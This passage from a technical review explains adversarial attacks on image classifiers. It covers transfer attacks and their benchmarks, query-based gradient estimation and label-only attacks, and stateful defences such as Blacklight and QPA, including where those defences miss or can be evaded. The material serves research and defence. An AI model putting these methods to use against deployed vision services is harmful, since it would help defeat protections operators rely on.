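An attack that does better on the surrogate may do worse on the target. Wang and colleagues compared many transfer attacks on 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs. They used a budget of 16/255 and, for most attacks, ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The table gives success rates on ResNet-50 and on two targets: VGG-16, another convolutional network, and ViT, a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how they relate to one another.

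| Attack on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| One FGSM step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% |
| Iterated FGSM | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |
| Iterated FGSM with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% |
| DIM | 98.7% | 71.0% | 27.5% |
| GRA | 97.5% | 84.6% | 46.3% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 95.3% | 68.4% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% |

Iterated FGSM, which is PGD without the random start, easily beat a single step on ResNet-50 but did worse on both targets. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the later steps overfitting to details of ResNet-50's loss surface that other models don't share. In *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare making an adversarial example to training a model, and sending it to the target to testing the model. On this analogy, attacking a single surrogate is like training on a single example.

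These rates need some caution because a budget of 16/255 is large. It lets every pixel change by up to 16 brightness levels, which can be visible in smooth areas such as sky, and is four times the usual budget for testing defended ImageNet models. The rates also include images that the target would have got wrong anyway. Iterated FGSM was counted as successful on 39.7% of images against a network that had undergone adversarial training (training on adversarial examples). Most of the other attacks scored only slightly higher, so most of this figure is probably the network's ordinary error rate.

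### Making the perturbation less specific

Momentum reduces overfitting by carrying the direction of earlier steps over into later ones:

gᵢ₊₁ = μ · gᵢ + ∇ₓL(xᵢ, y) / ‖∇ₓL(xᵢ, y)‖₁

xᵢ₊₁ = clip(xᵢ + α · sign(gᵢ₊₁)).

The constant μ controls how much of the old direction remains. Suppose μ is 1 and a pixel's rescaled gradients over four steps are 3, −1, 3 and −1. Iterated FGSM would alternately brighten and darken the pixel, leaving it where it started. With momentum, the running totals are 3, 2, 5 and 4, so the attack brightens the pixel at every step. In the benchmark, momentum raised the attack's success rate from 36.5% to 57.9% on VGG-16 and from 7.5% to 14.5% on ViT.

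Another approach is to compute the gradient on altered copies of the image. DIM randomly resizes and pads the image before each gradient calculation. Other attacks shift or rescale it, or mix in a little of another photograph. A perturbation that only works at exact pixel positions does badly on such copies, so the search moves away from it.

Blurring the gradient once gives roughly the same result as averaging it over many shifted copies of the image, and takes much less computation. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) combines this with DIM and attacks four ordinary networks together. The resulting images fooled eight defended models 82% of the time on average, even though the attack used no information about the defences.

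GRA averages the gradients at several random points near the current image. It also takes smaller steps where a pixel's gradient changes sign from one iteration to the next. Averaging over nearby points favours broad peaks in the loss over narrow ones, which should help with transfer. The target's loss surface differs slightly from the surrogate's, so an image at a narrow peak for the surrogate may have a low loss on the target, while an image on a broad peak is more likely to have a high loss on both.

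MEF searches directly for such flat regions, and reached 95.3% on VGG-16. But flatness is hard to measure. Two possible measures are the largest difference in loss within a small neighbourhood and the largest gradient there. Zhang and colleagues argue that a region with sharp changes nearby can look flat by either measure, and propose a weighted sum of the two.

OPS, the strongest attack in the table, combines random transformations with random perturbations of the image. It fooled ViT on 90.6% of images, so the difference between a convolutional network and a transformer does little to prevent transfer at this budget. Such attacks can require many gradient calculations per step, and Wang and colleagues recommend that researchers report the amount of computation used. They also found that several newer attacks did no better than older ones. Researchers had missed this because they compared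 their methods with weak baselines.

### Several surrogates at once, and chosen labels

If an image fools several different models, the weakness it exploits is less likely to be peculiar to one of them. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, used this idea for targeted attacks. Their attack searches for the x′ that minimises

−log( Σᵢ αᵢ pᵢ(t | x′) ) + λ‖x′ − x‖,

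where pᵢ(t | x′) is the probability that surrogate i gives to the chosen label t, and the weights αᵢ add up to 1.

Later versions average the surrogates' logits or losses instead of their probabilities. The choice affects how much weight the attack gives to a surrogate it has not yet fooled. Suppose one surrogate gives the chosen label a probability of 0.98 and another gives it 0.02. The average probability is 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.69. Averaging the two separate losses gives 1.97, and nearly all of it comes from the second surrogate.

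In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, attacking four convolutional networks together raised the momentum attack's success rate on two transformers, from 14.5% to 32.2% on ViT and from 28.1% to 65.3% on Swin. Attacking many randomly altered copies of one network helped less, reaching 18.2% on ViT, probably because the copies were too similar to one another.

Targeted attacks transfer less easily than untargeted ones. An untargeted attack only has to push the image out of the correct label's region, while a targeted attack has to reach one particular region, which may lie in a different direction for the target model than for the surrogate. Liu and colleagues found that untargeted examples transferred easily, but targeted examples made with existing methods almost never produced the chosen label on another model. When they used several surrogates together, a large proportion of targeted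 examples did. They also used this method to fool Clarifai.com, a commercial image classifier whose parameters they didn't have.

But ensembles did not fully solve the problem. In the 2026 benchmark, the basic ensemble attack got its chosen label on fewer than 1% of images for each of four transformers. L2T, which learns which image transformations to combine, did much better with ResNet-50 as its only surrogate, succeeding on 80.5% of images for VGG-16 and 41.5% for ViT. Against the adversarially trained network, every targeted attack except OPS succeeded on 0.3% of images or fewer. Ordinary errors rarely match a chosen label, so these low figures support the suspicion that most of the 39.7% above was ordinary error.

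### Why models share weaknesses

Goodfellow and colleagues presented their linear argument as the first explanation of transfer. If two linear classifiers learn similar weights, a perturbation that follows the signs of the first classifier's weights will also fool the second.

An attack can transfer even if the surrogate's weights match the target's fairly loosely. In the earlier example, with weights of equal size, the best perturbation at ε = 8/255 shifts the score by 0.96. If the two models' weights have the same sign for a fraction p of the inputs, the perturbation made for the surrogate shifts the target's score by (2p − 1) × 0.96. With 60% agreement, the shift is 0.19, about 11 times the shift from random noise. Changing the target's classification of an image with a score of 0.5 takes 76% agreement. At ε = 16/255 it takes only 63%, which helps to explain why researchers who study transfer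 use large values of ε.

For networks, what has to match is the gradients. If the attacker takes an L2 step of length ε along the surrogate's gradient, the target's loss rises by approximately

ε · ‖g‖ · cos θ,

where g is the target's gradient and θ is the angle between the two gradients. Transfer is therefore strong when the target's loss is steep and the gradients point in similar directions. Papernot and colleagues found that their surrogates' gradients were indeed correlated with the targets'.

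*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) identifies two main factors, the target's vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity. The target's vulnerability corresponds roughly to ‖g‖. The surrogate's complexity plausibly affects θ, since a very flexible surrogate can have an irregular loss surface, with gradients that are peculiar to that model. In the experiment by Szegedy and colleagues, the attack on the linear classifier with very small weights transferred far better than the one on the ordinary linear classifier. This is consistent with the role of complexity, but it is weak evidence because the changes to the inputs were also more than twice as large.

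In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues proposed that separately trained networks have aligned gradients because of the data they learn from. Photographs contain "non-robust features", patterns that help predict the label but that a tiny change to the image can alter. People don't notice these patterns, but networks learn them because they improve accuracy. Different networks trained on similar photographs learn many of the same patterns, so an attack that alters those patterns can fool all of them.

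"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tested whether the changes that fool a network contain patterns useful for classifying ordinary images. The researchers made a small targeted change to a photograph of a dog, for example, so that an existing network labelled it a cat, then added it to a new training set with the label "cat". To a person, it was simply a mislabelled dog. They did this for many images, trained a new network on the new set only, and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. If the changes were meaningless noise that happened to fool the first network, the new one should have learned nothing useful from them. Instead, it classified ordinary photographs correctly much of the time.

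The experiment is strong evidence that at least some perturbations contain patterns that also occur in real images of the chosen class, but it doesn't show that all transfer works this way. The altered images also carry information about the first network's decision rule, so the new network may partly have learned to reproduce that rule.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose a different mechanism. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons, which is possible if few of the features are present in any one image. The features' directions in the network's internal space then have to overlap, so activating one feature slightly activates others. Each effect is usually small, but an attacker can combine many of them. If 50 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, and the attacker raises each of them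 by 0.1, the target feature rises by 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5.

Gorton and Lewis tested this on toy models that had to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Models with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. They also studied ResNet-18 with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break down internal activity into a small number of features. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of robust versions more accurately, which suggests less superposition. At the last stage of the ordinary network, PGD images activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images, while FGSM images activated almost the same number as clean images.

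Gorton and Lewis believe that superposition could explain all the known facts about adversarial examples, including transfer, but none of their experiments measured transfer. Superposition would explain it only if separately trained networks packed their features together in similar ways. They also couldn't change the amount of superposition in a real network, so they couldn't determine how much of its vulnerability superposition causes. The mislabelled-dog experiment doesn't decide between the two theories either. Gorton and Lewis interpret it as showing that perturbations combine parts of useful features that interfere with one another, which would also give a new network something to learn from.

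### Whether robust models make better surrogates

If models share weaknesses because they learn the same fragile patterns, attacks built on a robust model should work poorly against an ordinary one, since the robust model relies less on those patterns. Two recent studies disagree about this.

In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) used four small architectures, each trained both normally and adversarially, as surrogates to attack larger models trained in either way. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) ran nine attacks on 181 models. The table gives the target's average error rate under attack. For Fenaux and colleagues, the robust surrogate is the one with median robustness.

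| Surrogate → target | Awad and colleagues, ImageNet, 16/255 | Fenaux and colleagues, ImageNet, 4/255 | Fenaux and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary → ordinary | 67.1% | 57.4% | 77.4% |
| Robust → ordinary | 73.4% | 32.4% | 26.8% |
| Ordinary → robust | 51.9% | 30.0% | 14.8% |
| Robust → robust | 86.8% | 32.6% | 21.3% |

Both studies found that attacks made with a robust surrogate work better against a robust target. Benchmarks that use only ordinary surrogates therefore underestimate the risk to defended models. On CIFAR-10, the best attack from a robust surrogate raised the defended models' error rate by 17.2 percentage points, compared with 4.6 for the best attack from an ordinary surrogate.

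Studies conflict on whether robust surrogates work better against ordinary targets. Awad and colleagues found them slightly better, but Fenaux and colleagues found them much worse. On ImageNet, attacks made with the robust surrogate raised the ordinary models' error rate by only about eight points, from 24.2% without any attack.

The budgets may explain much of this. Awad and colleagues trained their robust models to resist changes of only 2/255, then attacked them with a budget eight times as large. Fenaux and colleagues mostly took their robust models from a public collection of strong defences, and used the same budgets as that collection's own tests. Few perturbations within such a budget fool a strongly defended model, so the attacker has few to transfer.

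The results for LGV, one of the nine attacks, are consistent with this explanation. LGV trains the surrogate further at a high learning rate before attacking it, and Fenaux and colleagues suspect that this may remove some of the surrogate's robustness. With the most robust surrogate, LGV raised the error rate of ordinary CIFAR-10 models to 95.5%, compared with an average of 28.2% across all nine attacks. Fenaux and colleagues found that the degree of robustness made no consistent difference among robust surrogates, but they tested this only against defended targets.

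Awad and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on maps of which pixels most influenced a network's answer. For a picture of an ostrich, the robust network relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary one relied on feather texture and patches of background. They argue that different models are more likely to rely on the same object parts than on the same texture, so an attack on those parts transfers better. This seems to conflict with the theory that transfer comes from fragile patterns, but both may be right, depending on how large a change the attack is allowed to make. A change of 4/255 may alter only fragile patterns, while one of 16/255 may also disrupt more robust ones.

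### What the defender gets to see

A pure transfer attack sends nothing to the target model until the adversarial example is finished. Fenaux and colleagues point out that the attacker needs only one attempt, so limiting the number of queries helps little. Defences that look for similar queries have no earlier trial queries to compare with the input. A similarity defence therefore has to check that single input against the training data or a cleaned copy of the input.

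An attacker who trains a surrogate on the target's answers is easier to detect. In Papernot and colleagues' procedure, the attacker makes each new image by slightly changing an earlier one, so the queries contain many near-duplicates. But these queries come before the attack itself, and a defender who misses them won't have another chance to find a pattern. The attacker can also skip this stage by downloading a public model.

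A low transfer rate gives limited protection if the attacker doesn't care which image gets through. At a success rate of 14.5%, an attacker with many different photographs needs about seven attempts on average. The images look unrelated, so comparing the queries gives no grounds for flagging them.

Without feedback, the attacker cannot stop at the smallest change that works, so transfer attacks usually make larger changes, which may be easier to detect by checking a single input. However, the methods that make a perturbation less specific to one model can also help it survive cleaning. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, blurring the gradient made almost no difference to the momentum attack's success on VGG-16 or ViT, but raised it from 13.3% to 32.3% against diffusion purification. OPS reached 88.9% against the same defence.

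## Attacks that learn from the model's answers, and defences that compare queries

An attacker who has no good surrogate can learn from the target model's answers. In a query attack, the attacker sends an input, uses the answer to choose a slightly better one, and repeats this until the label is wrong and the change is within the budget. This gives the defender many inputs to examine, whereas a transfer attack may give only one.

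### Estimating the gradient from scores

If the target returns a probability for each label, the attacker can compute the loss at any point and measure its slope by trial and error. For a single input value i, the two-sided finite difference is

∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ ( L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ) ) / 2h,

where h is a small step and eᵢ changes value i alone. If the loss is 2.004 after brightening a pixel by 0.01 and 1.996 after darkening it by 0.01, the slope is about 0.008/0.02, or 0.4.

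Estimating each slope takes two queries. A colour photograph of 224×224 pixels has 150,528 values, so one full gradient takes 301,056 queries, and ten steps of PGD would take over three million.

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) describes ZOO, published in 2017, as the first attack of this kind. ZOO estimates the slopes for a few input values, adjusts those values, and moves on to others, without first estimating the full gradient. Its loss resembles the one in the Carlini-Wagner attack, but uses logarithms of the probabilities because the attacker can't see the logits. Later versions used fewer queries by changing groups of pixels together.

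NES, named after a technique called natural evolution strategies, changes every value at once. The attacker draws a random direction u, a list of random numbers as long as the image, and measures the slope along it. The gradient estimate is an average over n such directions:

ĝ = (1/n) · Σⱼ [ ( L(x + σuⱼ) − L(x − σuⱼ) ) / 2σ ] · uⱼ.

The number in square brackets is positive if moving along uⱼ raises the loss and negative if it lowers it, so multiplying by this number reverses the directions that lower the loss. The average over many directions approaches the true gradient.

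The estimate is very rough when it uses few directions. For an image with d values, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is about √(n/d) when n is much smaller than d. Fifty directions take 100 queries and give a cosine of √(50/150,528), or 0.018. A short step along this estimate raises the loss only 1.8% as much as an equally long step along the true gradient. But the estimate takes about 3,000 times fewer queries, so the loss rises about 55 times as much per query. Over many steps, the random errors partly cancel while the useful part of each step adds up.

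### Searching without a gradient

The Square attack, the random search in AutoAttack, changes the colours in a randomly placed square and keeps the change if the loss rises. Each trial takes one query, and the attack doesn't estimate a gradient. ECO, another score-based attack, also avoids gradients by turning the attack into a discrete optimisation problem.

### Working from labels alone

Many services return only a label. Most small changes to the input don't affect the label, so a finite difference is usually zero and gives the attacker no direction to follow.

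One solution is to make a score out of labels. In the label-only version of NES, the attacker sends many slightly noisy copies of an image and counts how many get the desired label. If 37 out of 50 copies come back as "cat", the score for "cat" is 0.74. This takes many queries. With the default settings in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019), one gradient estimate uses four noisy points with 50 copies of each, or 200 queries.

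The Boundary attack works in the opposite direction from most attacks. Suppose the attacker wants a picture of a dog that the model labels as a cat. The attack starts from a real picture of a cat and gradually moves it towards the dog, alternating between two kinds of step:

- a random sideways step, which follows the decision boundary and leaves the distance to the dog roughly unchanged;
- a small step inwards, x′ ← x′ + η(x − x′), where x is the dog and η is a small fraction.

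The attack keeps a step only if the label is still "cat". With η = 0.01, each successful inward step shortens the distance by 1%, so reducing it to a hundredth of its original length takes about 460 such steps, plus the sideways steps and failed attempts.

HopSkipJump speeds this up by estimating a gradient at the boundary. It first runs a binary search along the line from the current image to the original. Ten queries locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the line's length. The attack then queries noisy copies of the image at the boundary. The model labels some of these copies differently from others, so each answer is informative. The attack averages the noise directions, counting those that gave the desired label as positive and the others as negative. It takes a step in the resulting direction and repeats the binary search.

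### How many queries the attacks need

In *Query Provenance Analysis*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran six attacks on undefended models. The table gives the average number of queries per adversarial example. QEBA and SurFree are more recent label-only attacks.

| Attack | Answer used | Goal | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Scores | Targeted | 707 | 14,324 |
| Square | Scores | Untargeted | 390 | 346 |
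| Boundary | Label | Untargeted | 605 | 6,468 |
| HopSkipJump | Label | Targeted | 1,246 | 13,237 |
| QEBA | Label | Targeted | 2,620 | 15,425 |
| SurFree | Label | Untargeted | 167 | 645 |

On ImageNet, the Square attack needed about 870 times fewer queries than it takes to estimate one full gradient by finite differences. Chen and colleagues quote a 2019 price of $1.50 per 1,000 queries for Google's image service. At that price, 346 queries would cost about 52 cents.

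These counts depend heavily on the task. The budget was larger than usual, at 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or nearly 13 brightness levels. QEBA succeeded on only 53% of the ImageNet pictures. Chen and colleagues' targeted Boundary attack on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget took 14,720 queries on average, compared with 605 for the untargeted L2 version in the table. Their label-only NES attack took 325,200.

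### Why the queries resemble one another

The loss surface curves, so a slope measured over a long distance is inaccurate, and the trial points have to be close together. In label-only NES with default settings, the noisy copies differ from their centre by at most 0.001 per value, about a quarter of the smallest brightness step an ordinary image file can record. Each round also starts near the point where the previous one ended.

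The perturbation budget also keeps later queries close together. Two images within ε of the same original are at most 2ε apart, so any attack that tries several candidates within its budget has to send similar images.

On ImageNet, Li, Shan and colleagues found that consecutive queries in an attack were 20 to 380 times closer together, in L2 distance, than randomly chosen pairs of photographs. A defender who keeps earlier queries can therefore look for an attack in progress, even if no single query looks suspicious.

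### Measuring the distance to earlier queries

The detector that Chen and colleagues built keeps a separate store of recent queries for each user account. Because pixel distance is so sensitive to slight shifts, they instead compared queries with an encoder, a small network that turns each picture into 256 numbers. Its training minimises

‖E(a) − E(a′)‖² + max( 0, m² − ‖E(b) − E(c)‖² ).

Here a is a picture, a′ is an altered copy of it (for example, rotated, cropped or brightened), and b and c are different pictures. The first term reduces the distance between a and a′. The second increases the distance between b and c, but only until that distance reaches m.

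For each new query, the detector computes the mean distance to the 50 nearest stored queries and raises an alarm if that distance is below a threshold. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures would raise an alarm if a user sent them all in random order. Using more neighbours allows a higher threshold at the same false-positive rate, but it also delays the first possible alarm, because the detector must first store that many queries. The gain levels off at about 50 neighbours, so they chose that number.

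After an alarm, the service clears the stored queries and bans the account. Chen and colleagues therefore counted alarms per adversarial example, which is roughly the number of accounts an attacker would lose. Unmodified label-only NES triggered 6,377 alarms on average, and the Boundary attack triggered 288.

The detector could hardly have done better by this measure. As *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) points out, a detector that starts afresh after every alarm can raise at most one for every k + 1 queries, where k is the number of neighbours. With 50 neighbours, 325,200 queries allow at most 6,376 alarms and 14,720 allow 288, so it raised an alarm at practically every opportunity. (The count of 6,377 is one higher because the query numbers are rounded averages.)

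Both attacks nevertheless succeeded every time, because the experiment let the attacker continue after each alarm. Whether the detector would stop a real attacker depends on how hard it is to open accounts. Opening 288 accounts is a serious obstacle if each one needs a valid credit card, but much less of one if each needs only an email address.

### Blacklight's fingerprints

Li, Shan and colleagues assumed that attackers can get as many accounts as they want. Their system, Blacklight, therefore keeps one store for all users and rejects suspicious queries instead of banning accounts. It checks a CIFAR-10 picture as follows.

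1. Sort each of the 3,072 values, on a scale from 0 to 255, into bins 50 levels wide. This hides most very small changes.
2. Write the values in a row and take every run of 20 consecutive values, which gives 3,053 overlapping runs.
3. Compute a hash of each run, mixing in a secret random value. A hash is a short code that is the same for identical runs and completely different for runs that differ in any way. Nobody can feasibly work back from it to the pixels.
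4. Put the hashes in numerical order and keep the top 50 as the picture's fingerprint.
5. Flag the query if it shares more than 25 of its 50 hashes with any single earlier query.

Because the hashes are in numerical order, two nearly identical pictures have nearly the same 50 in their fingerprints. If a small change moves one value into a different bin, it alters at most 20 of the 3,053 runs. On average, that changes about 0.33 of the 50 hashes in the fingerprint (50 × 20/3,053). An attacker who doesn't know the secret value can't tell which runs the fingerprint contains.

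Fingerprints also make the search fast. Comparing one ImageNet picture with a million others pixel by pixel took 23 minutes on the researchers' server. With fingerprints, the defender looks up each hash in a table, and the search time barely grows with the number of stored queries.

Li, Shan and colleagues tested Blacklight on handwritten digits, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, against both versions of NES and the Boundary, ECO and HopSkipJump attacks. Blacklight detected every attack before it succeeded. On average, it raised the first alarm after 19 to 48 queries in the Boundary attack and after two to seven in the others. It flagged 62% to 95% of the queries in the Boundary attack and at least 95% in the others. Its false-positive rate on the test pictures was below 0.1%.

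When Blacklight rejected the queries it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. That result is less impressive for seven of the 20 combinations of attack and dataset, where fewer than half of the attacks finished within 100,000 queries even without a defence.

Future attacks will probably need fewer queries, so Li, Shan and colleagues simulated more efficient attacks by removing queries from the recorded ones. With 50 queries left in each attack, Blacklight detected at least 89% of each kind. With ten left, it still detected every ECO attack but only 31% of label-only NES attacks. They also simulated an attacker who could somehow infer the exact gradient from each answer. Such an attacker would need about three queries to carry out PGD on CIFAR-10, and Blacklight detected 81% of these attacks.

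The detector of Chen and colleagues can raise at most one alarm per 51 queries, so it can flag no more than 2% of them. Its designers relied on banning accounts to make each alarm expensive for the attacker. On CIFAR-10, it flagged only 1.0% to 1.8% of attack queries, and when Li, Shan and colleagues used it to reject queries without banning accounts, 78% to 100% of attacks still succeeded. Blacklight looks far better on CIFAR-10, but the comparison mostly shows how much the protection from Chen and colleagues' detector depends on what an account costs.

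Blacklight still works well against many newer attacks that weren't designed to evade it. In a test in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026), it detected 95% of attacks made with one existing label-only method and 100% of those made with the others. However, attackers who know how query comparison works have defeated early defences that use it, including Blacklight.

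### False alarms, storage and other limits

The low false-positive rates come mainly from tests on datasets of unrelated photographs. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* tested Blacklight on harmless sequences including, for each of two models, 100 sets of stills from fixed cameras. Blacklight flagged all 100 with its CIFAR-10 settings and 96 with its ImageNet settings. After tuning, it flagged none but detected only 53% and 41% of the attack sequences.

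How much harm a false alarm does depends on how the service responds. A user loses one answer if Blacklight rejects a harmless picture, but an honest customer with a security camera could lose access if a service bans accounts automatically.

A shared store also makes accidental matches more likely. Suppose one in a million pairs of unrelated pictures matches. A new picture compared with a million stored ones then has a 63% chance of at least one false match, if the comparisons are independent. The defender can delete old queries sooner to reduce these matches, but is then less likely to notice a slow attack.

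Storage is cheap. A Blacklight fingerprint has 50 hashes of 32 bytes each, so a million fingerprints take up 1.6 gigabytes. Chen and colleagues estimated that a customer sending 1,800 queries a minute for 100 hours would generate 5.5 gigabytes of encodings, which would cost about 14 cents a month to store. Storing encodings or hashes also poses less privacy risk than storing the pictures.

The defender still has to clear the store at some point, and an attacker can wait for that. Li, Shan and colleagues calculated that if Blacklight cleared its store every day, the fastest attack they tested would take about three years to complete this way. Chen and colleagues estimated that if a service using their detector kept queries for 100 hours, the attack they considered most effective would take more than a year to complete without raising an alarm.

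Query comparison doesn't stop an attacker who doesn't care which picture the model gets wrong. Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier was 92% accurate, so someone sending ordinary, unrelated pictures would find an error after about 13 attempts. Query comparison also misses pure transfer attacks, so Chen and colleagues combined it with a form of adversarial training, which raised the classifier's error rate on clean pictures from 7.8% to 14.6%.

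### The trade-off between detection and false positives

A defender can catch queries that are further apart by loosening the definition of "similar", but legitimate users' pictures will then match more often. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derived a limit on how well any detector of a certain kind can perform.

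Their detector turns each picture x into features H(x) and flags two pictures if the distance between their features is at most τ. The features have to follow pixel distance to some extent:

K_L · ‖a − b‖ ≤ ‖H(a) − H(b)‖ ≤ K_U · ‖a − b‖.

The constants K_L and K_U limit how much the features can shrink or stretch the distance between any two pictures a and b. The attacker adds Gaussian noise δ to a picture, with standard deviation β per value. Let M be the average distance between two natural pictures, and let α be the share of natural pairs that the detector flags by mistake. The proof has three steps.

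1. The detector flags every natural pair whose pixel distance is at most τ/K_U. By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction K_U·M/τ of pairs are further apart than that, so α is at least 1 − K_U·M/τ.
2. Rearranging this gives τ ≤ K_U·M/(1 − α). A defender who tolerates fewer false positives therefore has to accept a lower cap on the threshold.
3. The detector can flag the noisy copy only if the length of the noise, ‖δ‖, is at most τ/K_L.

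Together these give

detection rate ≤ P( ‖δ‖ ≤ (K_U/K_L) · M/(1 − α) ).

The limit on detection falls if the defender allows fewer false positives or the attacker uses larger noise. But the limit is very loose. Since K_U/K_L is at least 1, it stays close to 100% until the noise is larger than the average distance between two unrelated pictures, which would obscure the original picture. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out an excellent detector for the small changes that real attacks use.

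Hooda and colleagues tested the features used by Blacklight and by PIHA, a detector that hashes a blurred version of the picture's colours. They estimated false-positive rates on up to a million pictures from each of two datasets. In every setting, a higher detection rate came with more false positives, and larger noise made the trade-off worse. On ImageNet, both detectors did badly once the noise had a standard deviation above 0.01 (about 2.6 brightness levels).

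Blacklight's own tests show the same pattern. With a perturbation budget of 0.2, four times the usual one in those tests, Blacklight detected only 40% of Boundary attacks on CIFAR-10. Lowering the required number of matching hashes from more than 25 to more than 15 raised this to 95%, but increased the false-positive rate from approximately zero to 0.74%. Detection of HopSkipJump at this budget stayed at 40%.

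Larger noise also reduces the attacker's progress per query. Hooda and colleagues found that gradients estimated from more widely spaced points were less accurate, so following them raised the loss less.

### Comparing whole sequences

Blacklight compares a new query with one earlier query at a time. QPA, a system by Li, Zhang and colleagues, instead analyses the pattern formed by a whole group of queries. It builds a graph in which each query is a point. Each new query is linked to the most similar earlier one, if the two are similar enough, and the link's weight equals their similarity. In an attack, the queries typically spread out around one picture, move a short distance and spread out again, which produces a large, regular tree. Honest queries mostly stay separate or form small, irregular groups.

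QPA adds up the weights in each connected group. Suppose an attack sends 200 queries, each with a similarity of 0.3 to its closest predecessor. No single pair would reach a threshold of 0.5, but the 199 links add up to about 60. Two near-identical photographs might have a similarity of 0.95, but they form only one link, so their total is only 0.95. A statistical test picks out groups with unusually large totals, and a small neural network then checks whether their shape resembles that of an attack.

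The table gives the share of attack queries that each detector flagged on ImageNet.

| Attack | Blacklight | QPA |
|---|---|---|
| NES | 98% | 99% |
| Square | 98% | 99% |
| Boundary | 3% | 99% |
| HopSkipJump | 95% | 98% |
| QEBA | 94% | 97% |
| SurFree | 5% | 99% |

Blacklight's result against the Boundary attack is surprising, because its designers had reported 95% on ImageNet. The designers used the targeted version of the attack, while Li, Zhang and colleagues used the untargeted one, which may explain part of the difference. In the newer test, Blacklight raised its first alarm after about nine Boundary queries on average, but it let almost all the other queries through. A detector can therefore detect nearly every attack and still do little to stop it if its only response is to reject the queries it flags.

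QPA's false-positive rate on ImageNet was at most 0.06%, compared with 0.09% to 0.14% for Blacklight. But QPA needed about 18 queries to raise its first alarm, while Blacklight needed between two and nine. QPA also flagged fewer QEBA queries on CIFAR-10, 76% compared with 95% for Blacklight.

Li, Zhang and colleagues also tested an existing adaptive method for evading query comparison. It succeeded in 77.63% of attempts against Blacklight and 4.08% against QPA. However, they trained QPA's neural network on examples of the same six attacks that they used to test it, so an attack whose queries form a different pattern might be harder to detect.

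### Following the scores over time

Defences that graph similar queries may still flag a long video from a fixed camera, since its frames also resemble one another. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* therefore also checks how the model's scores change. In an attack, each query depends on earlier answers, so the score for the original label tends to drift. According to the paper, the score should vary without any pattern over time when the pictures are similar but harmless.

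The detector first collects similar queries into groups, using randomised fingerprints somewhat like Blacklight's. Once a group has at least 15 queries, the detector takes the label that the model gave to the first one and lists the model's score for that label on each query in turn. It then applies the Ljung–Box test, which computes

Q = n(n + 2) · Σₖ ρₖ² / (n − k),

where n is the number of queries and ρₖ is the correlation between scores that are k queries apart. If the order of the scores is random, these correlations are close to zero and Q is small. A steady decline such as 0.91, 0.88, 0.86, 0.83 and so on makes neighbouring scores strongly correlated and Q large. The defender can apply this test even if users see only labels, because the model computes the scores anyway.

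For each of the two models, the detector flagged all 100 attack sequences and none of the 300 harmless ones, which included the camera stills that Blacklight had flagged. The researchers set its thresholds using only the Square attack, yet it also detected the Boundary attack, two versions of HopSkipJump and another score-based attack. This makes it more likely that the detector would also catch new attacks.

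The result was less clean when the researchers mixed attack queries with 5,000 unrelated pictures and 2,000 camera stills. On ImageNet, the average false-positive rate was 6%, compared with 42% for Blacklight. (The paper defines this rate in two ways, so these may be shares of the flagged queries instead of shares of the harmless ones.)

The second check also takes time. The detector identified attacks within about 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. That is early enough against an attack that needs thousands of queries, but 45 queries is 13% of the 346 that the Square attack needed on average for an ImageNet picture.

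Video could still cause false alarms if its frames are close together in time. Frames a fraction of a second apart usually get similar scores, and a camera filming a sunset would produce a steady drift without any attacker.

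## Attacks that are not small changes: patches, physical objects, natural images and text

An attacker who can put a sticker on a road sign, or choose which of a thousand photographs to upload, has little reason to keep within a norm limit. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) dropped the limit in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*. They call an image an unrestricted adversarial example if it looks realistic to people but the model labels it differently than they do. This includes many unaltered photographs.

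These attacks differ greatly in how unusual their inputs are. A printed patch may look unlike anything in the training data, but a model can also misclassify an ordinary photograph.

### Patches

An adversarial patch is a small picture that makes a classifier report a chosen label when it appears anywhere in view. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, paste a patch p over part of a photograph and search for the p that maximises

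E[ log P(t | A(p, x, l, s)) ].

Here A(p, x, l, s) is photograph x with patch p placed at location l after the patch is rotated and rescaled by s. The chosen label is t, and E is the average over random photographs, locations and transformations. In each round, the attacker draws some of these combinations, computes the gradient for the patch's pixels and adjusts them. A pattern that works only at one angle or against one background has a low average, so the adjustments change it.

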